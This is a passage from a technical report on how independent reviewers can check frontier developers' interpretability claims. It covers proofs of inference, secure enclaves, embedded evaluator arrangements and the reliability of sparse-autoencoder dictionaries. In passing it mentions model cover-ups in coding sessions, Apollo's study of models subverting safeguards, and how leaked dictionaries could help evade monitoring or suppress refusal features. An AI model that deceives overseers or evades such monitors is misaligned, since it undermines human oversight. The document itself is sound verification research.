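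The comparison works only if the service samples from the model's unaltered probabilities and the reviewer has the whole context, including any hidden instructions and reasoning. Safeguards can change replies even when the weights are the same, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The reviewer should collect the public replies through ordinary accounts, since a developer could send a known reviewer's traffic to a special copy of the model.

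Even if the outputs match perfectly, the activations may not be real. A reviewer can partly test the activations near the output. After a final rescaling, a model multiplies its last activation by a fixed matrix to get token scores. A reviewer with enough rescaled activations and their scores can solve for that matrix, then check whether it predicts the scores on new tokens. If it doesn't, the outputs didn't come from those activations. This test doesn't check the earlier layers, and a developer may object to it because it reveals part of the weights to the reviewer.

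Goyal and colleagues studied a related trick, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching it, and the early hidden layers helped most. They tested this on 1,500 small classifiers, so the results are encouraging for reviewers of language models but don't yet give them a method.

### What cryptographic proofs of inference can show

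Cryptography can tie a reply to a set of weights without revealing them. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators, describes FlashProve, a prototype that does this. The provider publishes a commitment, which works like the hash above. For each reply, it can then produce a proof that the committed model generated those tokens, and the recipient checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

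The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the performance figures. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100 chip then proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

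Proving a reply costs roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating it. That rules out proving everything, but a reviewer doesn't need everything. FlashProve works after the fact, so the provider could serve replies normally and prove a random sample that the reviewer picks later, as long as the service computes replies in a form the prover can reproduce. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the GPU bill. If the provider had used another model for 1% of replies, a sample of 300 would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time:

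$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

Context length is a bigger obstacle for safety claims. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a limit of 1,024 tokens of context per request. The cover-ups described in the Mythos Preview card came from coding sessions, which can run far longer.

A valid proof shows that particular weights produced a particular reply. It doesn't show that the model is safe. It also doesn't show that the developer used those weights for the analysis in its system card, unless the card gives the same commitment to them. Nor does it show that a probe reading is genuine. Cryptographers could in principle extend the method to probe scores, because activations are intermediate results of the computation that FlashProve proves, but the prototype proves only replies.

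The proof system itself also needs checking. The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec reports that there is no guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The prover has not been formally verified, but a bug there shouldn't get a false proof past a sound verifier, though it might leak information or make honest proofs fail.

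### Secure enclaves and the glass-box proposal

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose contents are encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The hardware can also sign a statement of what code it has loaded, a process called attestation. If the approved code calculates a hash of the weights as they load, the reviewer can use the signed record to confirm which model they tested. The reviewer then trusts the chip's maker and the approved code instead of the developer's word.

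Evaluators have already used an enclave to test a commercial model. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises an August report from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on its test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. After the parties approved the code, the encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted prompts went into Google's enclave, which kept the weights secret from AVERI and the prompts secret from Google. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. The test used unpublished prompts from a safety benchmark, so it demonstrated the secrecy arrangements only for a model's outputs. Checking an interpretability claim would require the same protection for the model's internals.

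*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a "glass-box" design that puts the model in confidential-computing hardware and adds two layers of software. The first, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, gives reviewers a standard way to request signals from inside the model without seeing its raw parameters. The second, a "governed egress pipeline", controls what leaves the protected hardware, so that a reviewer can't gradually collect enough to rebuild the model. The paper offers three ways to set up the system, each dividing trust between the parties differently, in the hope that developers will accept at least one.

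According to the paper, the hardware is ready for production use. The instrumentation layer, which interpretability reviewers need, is still a design that has to be built and tested. Its details will determine which claims reviewers can check. For example, an interface that returned only probe scores would rule out steering. Limits on data leaving the enclave would matter less if reviewers could train dictionaries inside it and take out only the results.

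Attestation from an enclave can show which weights the reviewer examined, but not which weights the developer uses to serve customers. The developer could address this by spot-checking its public service with proofs of inference, provided that someone trustworthy confirmed that the enclave's hash and the proof system's commitment refer to the same weights.

How much of this a reviewer needs depends on how much they distrust the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and judges the top two not yet feasible. For now, a reviewer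 can make substitution harder and accidental mismatches easier to find, but shouldn't claim to have ruled out cheating by a determined developer.

### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers who work on site can learn things that no file or enclave contains. They can watch training as it happens, see which snapshot an analysis used, and ask which experiments failed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for on-site review using the example of a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents caused the breach during development, so testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught it.

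The outside investigation that followed was narrow. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

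| Assessor | Task | Length and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analysing model internals to monitor, debug and align training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a further test of OpenAI's monitoring is planned |
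| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site; a public report |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the task closest to this report's subject. It will use its own platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models. But the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), names OpenAI's own researchers as the "primary audience", who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

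That work could still make the models safer, and Goodfire says it will publish findings as the collaboration progresses. But the work is different from checking a claim on the public's behalf. If Goodfire publishes nothing about a problem, readers can't conclude that it looked for it and found nothing.

OpenAI's relationship with Goodfire could also affect Goodfire's independence. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire still has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it depends on OpenAI's cooperation and might receive another offer. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, two of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Readers of Goodfire's findings should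 look for those disclosures.

### Redactions, attestations and the critics

Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, negotiated more explicit terms with OpenAI for its public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

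Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the group's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work. This right would matter a great deal to anyone reviewing an interpretability claim. If four earlier probes had failed, for example, the employees who built them would know, but there might be no written record. Under Apollo's terms, a reviewer who heard about the failures informally but could not get an attestation could still tell readers that an important question had gone unanswered.

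Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepted a stricter limit on publication. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under a similar rule, an outside reviewer probably could not have included Anthropic's findings about early versions of Mythos Preview in a public report.

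In other respects, Transluce's terms protect its independence. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

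In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors in all four arrangements have narrow scopes and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. Von Arx adds that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the messaging tool employees use to discuss their work.

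OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and OpenAI has a process for giving statements about what they learn informally. The company told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

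The pilots go well beyond six days and seven questions, and no law required OpenAI to run them. But the critics are right that a list of approved contacts is a poor way to find out what a developer left out, because the reviewer may not know whom to ask for. Private messages are also among the most likely places to find a record of an experiment that someone tried once and dropped.

### Anthropic's arrangements

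Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026 (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

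The agreement with Accenture raises its own question about independence. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The work includes alignment assessments, so Accenture may review claims about model internals made by Anthropic, its business partner.

A reviewer can see a lot of evidence that it is then unable to publish, as happened with METR's first report under its new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it was removing confidential information that could help competitors. The report concerns the use of AI to speed up AI research,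 not interpretability, but the terms would raise the same problem for either subject.

Working on site gives a reviewer the most evidence, but the resulting report may be the hardest for readers to check. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can now rely on METR's judgement, which is an improvement, but can't repeat METR's reasoning from the published report. An enclave test with a signed record would answer fewer questions, but other people could verify the answers.

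*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026) recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Frequent reports would help only if redactions left enough detail in them. METR offers a useful example of how to handle redactions. Its agreement let it disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A reviewer of an interpretability claim could negotiate the same right before starting, and list each probe, dictionary and steering result as published, seen but withheld, or never supplied.

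## Using publicly released dictionaries

Unlike the options in the previous section, public dictionaries don't require the developer's cooperation. A reviewer can download one along with the open-weight model it belongs to and rerun every step. The results can't settle a claim about Claude or GPT, but they show how reliable a given kind of evidence is.

### What is available

Google DeepMind has published the broadest sets of dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion one. Most are for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It adds transcoders and includes a version of every dictionary fine-tuned for the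 matching chat model, using that model's replies to users' prompts. Safety claims are usually about chat models, so the second set is more useful to a reviewer.

The main addition in 2026 is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope*, which provides SAEs for every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, six of them base models. Llama Scope covers Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and Goodfire has published SAEs for single layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

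In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) published code and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old open model. They also trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, but released only a viewer for it. Readers can browse the texts that activate a GPT-4 feature but can't test the feature on a text of their own, which is the usual limit for closed models.

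Someone who doesn't want to write code can start with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demonstrates safety-relevant features in the largest Gemma 3 chat model. The menu on Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page also offers steering, evaluation scores, data exports and a tool for tracing circuits.

### What a usable release contains

To use a released dictionary, a reviewer needs the file of feature directions, the hook point (the exact place in the model's computation where the dictionary reads activations), and several other details.

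| Item | Why a reviewer needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including any thresholds | To run new texts | OpenAI's GPT-4 viewer doesn't include them |
| Layer and hook point | A dictionary fits only one place in the model | Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs at three places in each layer |
| Training data | A concept that was rare in the data may have no feature | *Qwen-Scope* used in-house data, which outsiders can't inspect |
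| Normalisation | Activations on the wrong scale turn on the wrong features | Gao and colleagues rescaled each activation to length one; Gemma Scope 2 needs no rescaling by the user |
| Labels, with the texts behind them | To judge whether a label fits | Neuronpedia shows them for many dictionaries |
| Evaluation scores | To confirm that the reviewer has loaded everything correctly | Lieberum and colleagues published scores for each SAE |
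| Code | To settle details that the description leaves out | Gao and colleagues released theirs |

With these public releases, a reviewer can rerun a claim from start to finish. For example, the Qwen Team found that a Qwen3 model sometimes switched to Chinese while answering in English. They traced one such reply to feature 6159, and the Chinese disappeared when they suppressed that feature. An outsider could repeat the experiment, try it on a hundred other replies and suppress random features for comparison. Nobody outside Anthropic can run these tests on the "strategic manipulation" feature in Mythos Preview.

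### Testing a dictionary before relying on it

A reviewer should first count how many features are active on an average token, a number researchers call $L_0$. A lower $L_0$ makes the features easier to interpret but reproduces the activation less accurately. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *SAEBench* that 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. If the count on the transcripts under review is far from the dictionary's published figure, the normalisation may be wrong or the transcripts may be unlike the training data.

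Dead features never activate. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in some of their tests, compared with 7% in the finished GPT-4 dictionary. They also cite an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. A dictionary's advertised size can therefore be much larger than the number of concepts it covers.

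Variance explained measures how well the dictionary copies activations:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the copy, $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. A score of 1 means the copy is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average activation.

A very high score can be misleading, as Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed. Many language models produce a few enormous values on certain tokens, often the first one in a text, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. A dictionary that copies this direction well gets an excellent score even if it copies everything else badly. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained share of the rest is roughly

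$$\frac{1}{1-w}$$

times the published figure. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Delisle and Tan also tested public dictionaries. The correction hardly mattered for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope or OpenAI's GPT-2 set, but it roughly doubled the unexplained share for Gemma Scope 2. For *Qwen-Scope* it multiplied the unexplained share by about 99, though almost all of that gap disappeared when they excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme values. The Qwen Team also excluded such activations in training, so its dictionaries are probably sound on ordinary tokens. But the large correction shows how much a score can depend on a filtering rule, and Delisle and Tan note that the Qwen Team didn't specify its cutoff.

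### Why 98% of the loss recovered can be a poor result

Researchers also test whether the model still works when it has to use the copy. They splice the dictionary in, meaning that they replace the real activation with $\hat{x}$ and let the model carry on. They then measure the model's loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the correct next tokens, so lower is better. Karvonen and colleagues define the loss recovered as

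$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the dictionary spliced in, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero, which in effect removes the layer.

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the dictionary is 2.2 and the loss with the layer removed is 12.0. The score is

$$\frac{2.2-12.0}{2.0-12.0} = \frac{-9.8}{-10.0} = 0.98$$

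or 98%. This sounds nearly perfect because the comparison is so lenient. Setting a whole layer of the residual stream to zero wrecks the model, and almost anything looks good beside a wrecked model. A dictionary that raised the loss to 3.0 would still score 90%, although the model would typically give the correct token only about 37% of its former probability.

Gao and colleagues reported a real case similar to this example. Their GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the dictionary spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The dictionary's reconstruction was missing much of what GPT-4 had gained from the other 90%, so any search through the features would miss it too.

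The average increase in loss can also come from a small share of the tokens. In the worked example, the loss rises by an average of 0.2 per token. If the whole increase fell on 2% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by an average of 10, and the model would be nearly useless on them. A reviewer would want to know whether those were the tokens where the model chose between reporting a failed test and covering it up.

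*Line of Sight* (2025) describes a failure of this kind in a model that handles both images and text. The SAEs' loss recovered was fairly competitive with results from text-only models. But when the researchers spliced in an SAE at every token and gave the model multiple-choice questions about images, its accuracy fell to near chance and it couldn't give a coherent answer. They blamed the training data, which was mainly image captions and simple instructions.

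Reviewers should ask for the plain increase in loss, which McDougall and colleagues use as one of their main measures, and for benchmark results with the dictionary spliced in. Both should come from transcripts like those in the safety claim.

### SAEBench

A dictionary can reconstruct a model's activations accurately and still consist of useless features, so Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, a set of eight tests. Some check whether single features match known concepts, and others check whether changing one fact leaves related facts unchanged. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

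Karvonen and colleagues ran the tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. SAEs that were better at copying did not reliably do better on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, were slightly worse at copying but much better at keeping concepts apart. They advise against combining the results into one score because different uses need different strengths.

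The most relevant test for a claim of absence measures feature absorption. A feature for words starting with S might activate on only 95% of them because more specific features activate on the rest instead. A deception feature could have similar gaps. Absorption got worse as the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, though only slightly for the Matryoshka design, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a larger dictionary is safer.

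Some of the tests are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the measures now in SAEBench and recommended dropping two, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. At some settings, SAEs with more training scored lower on both. Chanin also created a perfect dictionary using *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a set of artificial activations built from known features. This dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on Spurious Correlation Removal.

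Chanin found a newer probing test, based on 113 datasets instead of five, to be the most reliable, but even that test struggled to separate variants of the same design. A reviewer can use SAEBench to reject a bad dictionary, but small differences in score between two good ones mean little. McDougall and colleagues say there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of quality. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, their team had already made basic research on SAEs a lower priority by the time of that release.

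### Do SAEs beat random baselines?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well a dictionary scores if part of it is random. They began with artificial data containing 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the best found 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is discouraging for safety work, because a feature for deliberate sabotage would probably be rare. But real features occur together in ways the artificial ones didn't, so the percentages may not apply to real models.

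They then trained SAEs on layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three null baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change, but the SAE still learns when to use each one.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each feature are random, but the SAE learns the directions and the activation thresholds.

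The table gives the results for one common design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Detecting a concept with five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

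The soft-frozen version also had an explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in every comparison and did significantly better in about two thirds of the tests of concept detection and fact editing, so "match" is too strong for some of these results. The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. It can still learn a lot, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature.

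The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test, and its most worrying result is for concept detection. With random directions, it scored 0.692, against 0.721 for a trained decoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will align with almost any concept by chance. If a developer searches a million features for "deception" and finds a good match, that match may therefore be due to chance.

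Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure. Each of their training runs took about 12 hours on one GPU, so a reviewer could do this for a small open model. For a closed model, the reviewer could ask the developer to run the baselines on the task in the safety claim, such as separating lies from honest mistakes.

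### Why a public dictionary can't check a closed model

A feature direction is a list of numbers that has meaning only at one place in one model. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 numbers and Qwen3-8B's have 4,096, so a direction from one can't be multiplied with an activation from the other. Even if the lengths matched, the direction wouldn't carry over, because each model learns its own way of representing information during training, and the hundredth number in one has no connection with the hundredth in another. A reviewer who finds a working deception feature in Gemma has therefore learned nothing directly about whether Claude has one, or whether Anthropic labelled Claude's correctly.

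Outside researchers can use public dictionaries to show that a method is weak, as *The Secret Agenda* did with Gemma Scope's deception labels. Such tests don't establish how far findings from open models apply to closed ones.

### Releasing the developer's own dictionary

A developer could remove part of the problem by publishing its dictionary while keeping the model secret. A reviewer could then make several checks without running the model. They could search the labels for concepts that the developer never mentioned, count the features related to deception and look for near-duplicates with different labels. If the developer also published its emotion vectors, the reviewer could make the geometric comparison that Peiris proposed for the concealment features.

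The dictionary would be much more useful with stored activations, because the reviewer could then rerun the developer's analysis on the same transcripts and measure how much of the activations the dictionary's reconstruction missed. A hash of the dictionary published beforehand would help show that the developer had used the same one for its system card.

Publication also carries risks. The directions reveal the size of the model's activations and something about how it organises concepts, which competitors might find useful. The example texts attached to features could expose private or copyrighted training data. Attackers could learn from the labels which features the developer monitors, although they would need the model's weights or activations to test directly whether they had evaded the monitoring. If the weights leaked, the dictionary would make it easier to find and suppress the features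 involved in refusing dangerous requests.

Most of these risks come from giving the dictionary to everyone. A developer could instead give the full dictionary to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement or inside a secure enclave, and publish its hash, its quality scores and a viewer with sensitive examples removed. OpenAI has published such a viewer for GPT-4, a closed model.

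## Training an independent dictionary to test a claim about a feature

Even with a published dictionary, a reviewer can't tell whether a feature would appear again if the developer retrained the dictionary. An SAE's weights start as random numbers, so two training runs on identical data can produce different features. If a system card relies on a "deception" feature, that feature might reflect something in the model or might be an accident of one run. A reviewer can investigate by training new dictionaries on the same model and looking for the feature in them.

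The test has five steps:

1. Obtain activations from the model version, layer and hook point that the developer used.
2. Before seeing any results, write down the dictionary size, the sparsity, the number of runs, the test transcripts and the score that will count as a match.
3. Train several dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting values.
4. Find the feature in each new dictionary that is closest to the developer's.
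5. Check the matches on text that none of the dictionaries trained on. Then suppress each matched feature while the model runs, and compare the effects.

### Getting enough activations

The first step can involve a huge amount of data. If each activation has 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, a billion tokens take up

$$10^9 \times 8192 \times 2 \approx 1.64 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 16.4 terabytes for a single layer. Copying that over a one-gigabit connection takes a day and a half, and many developers would refuse to let so much data leave the building.

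A reviewer can train a dictionary without storing all the model's activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, streamed text through a model, trained on each selected activation once and then discarded it. For a closed model, the reviewer could do this on the developer's machines or in a secure enclave.

A reviewer who trains a dictionary on too little data could miss most of the developer's features and wrongly blame the developer, even if the dictionary reconstructs activations well. On Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million. But with one common design, only 2% of the features in the 5-million-token dictionary had a close counterpart in the 500-million-token one. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%.

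Independent runs might agree even less than those figures indicate. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that Google DeepMind's team told them every SAE in Gemma Scope started from one seed. They think this probably explains another team's success in matching features between neighbouring layers. A reviewer should ask which seed the developer used and choose different ones.

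The training text matters too. A feature active on one token in a million will be active only about 50 times in 50 million tokens. The reviewer should use the developer's mix of text if possible, and make sure the training text includes transcripts like those in the claim.

### Two ways to match features

The usual method compares decoder directions. If the developer's feature has direction $d$ and the reviewer's features have directions $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, the match score is the highest cosine similarity:

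$$\max_j \frac{d \cdot e_j}{\lVert d \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

Researchers commonly count 0.7 or more as a match. The developer has to release only one direction, not a whole dictionary.

Among a million random directions with 8,192 numbers each, the closest to $d$ would typically score only about 0.06. Real features cluster in some parts of the space, though, so unrelated ones can score higher. The reviewer needs a null baseline, such as the best score from an untrained dictionary of the same size, because larger dictionaries produce more chance matches. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, even untrained SAEs matched human concepts better when they were larger.

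Published agreement figures can be hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures for each pair of dictionaries: the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine is above 0.7, and a stricter share that also considers the encoder. All three ignore the sign of the cosine, so two features pointing in opposite directions count as a match. A reviewer should keep the sign, because a feature pointing the opposite way would push the activation away from "deception".

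The other method compares when features are active. The developer supplies the feature's strength $f$ on every token of some agreed transcripts. The reviewer runs the new dictionaries on activations from the same transcripts and looks for the feature whose strengths $g_j$ rise and fall most closely with $f$:

$$\max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f-\mu_f)(g_j-\mu_j)]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu$ is a feature's average strength and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. This calculation doesn't require the weights of the model or the developer's dictionary. *Towards Universality* (2024) used it on a million tokens to match features between two models with different architectures, whose feature directions couldn't be compared.

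When correlating two features, the reviewer must include the tokens on which only one of them is active. Suppose each feature is active on 1,000 of a million tokens, but they overlap on only 500. If each feature is counted as on or off, their correlation is about 0.5. If their activation strengths agreed on the 500 shared tokens, a correlation computed from those tokens alone would be close to 1. *SharedSAE* (2026) keeps the zero activations for this reason.

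The two measures often agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found a close relationship between them for two GPT-2 dictionaries at cosines above 0.5 ($R^2 = 0.87$). Calculating both is still worthwhile when the developer allows it, because features with similar directions can be active on different text. Two features can also have different directions but be active together throughout a narrow set of transcripts, as "deception" and "being graded" might be in a set of coding tests.

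### How often the same feature comes back

Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched features one to one between dictionaries, first by encoder patterns and then by decoder directions, each time choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The share was 42% in dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one dictionary.

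Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its label predicted its activity well, but its similarity to the feature it was paired with in another dictionary was only about 0.10. Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew, which is discouraging for anyone checking a developer's million-feature dictionary.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that much better agreement is possible with the right design and training. They trained three dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, using the TopK design, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token. The average cosine similarity between matched features rose steadily during training and reached 0.80.

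The two results are compatible. An average of 0.80 can include many poor matches, the dictionaries were an eighth of the size of those for Llama, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best agreement. The rarest features, active on at most 2.4 tokens per million, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. This difference matters for safety claims because a feature for deliberate deception is probably one of the rarer ones.

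The two teams disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than the older kind with a sparsity penalty, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent. A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), supports Paulo and Belrose on this point, although its more stable dictionaries copied activations less accurately. The safest choice for a reviewer is therefore to use the developer's own design.

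Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each feature. About half of the features had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth had one in 5% or fewer. Longer training made features more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did. When the team repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, but machine-written labels for the features could still score well. Retraining the dictionary can therefore expose a meaningless feature that has a convincing label.

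Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report the most optimistic evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different texts still shared 26% to 59% of their features. Common features were the most likely to persist, which again suggests that a rare deception feature would be less likely to persist than the average feature. The results also may not carry over to the middle layers of a chat model, which have a separate activation for every token.

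### Why two sound dictionaries can disagree

Researchers once hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. Leask and colleagues tested this in two ways.

Some features from larger dictionaries reduced the copying error when added to smaller ones, so the smaller dictionaries had been missing information. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest features in a dictionary half its size had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. A reviewer who trains a smaller dictionary than the developer's may fail to find a feature simply because the dictionary is too small.

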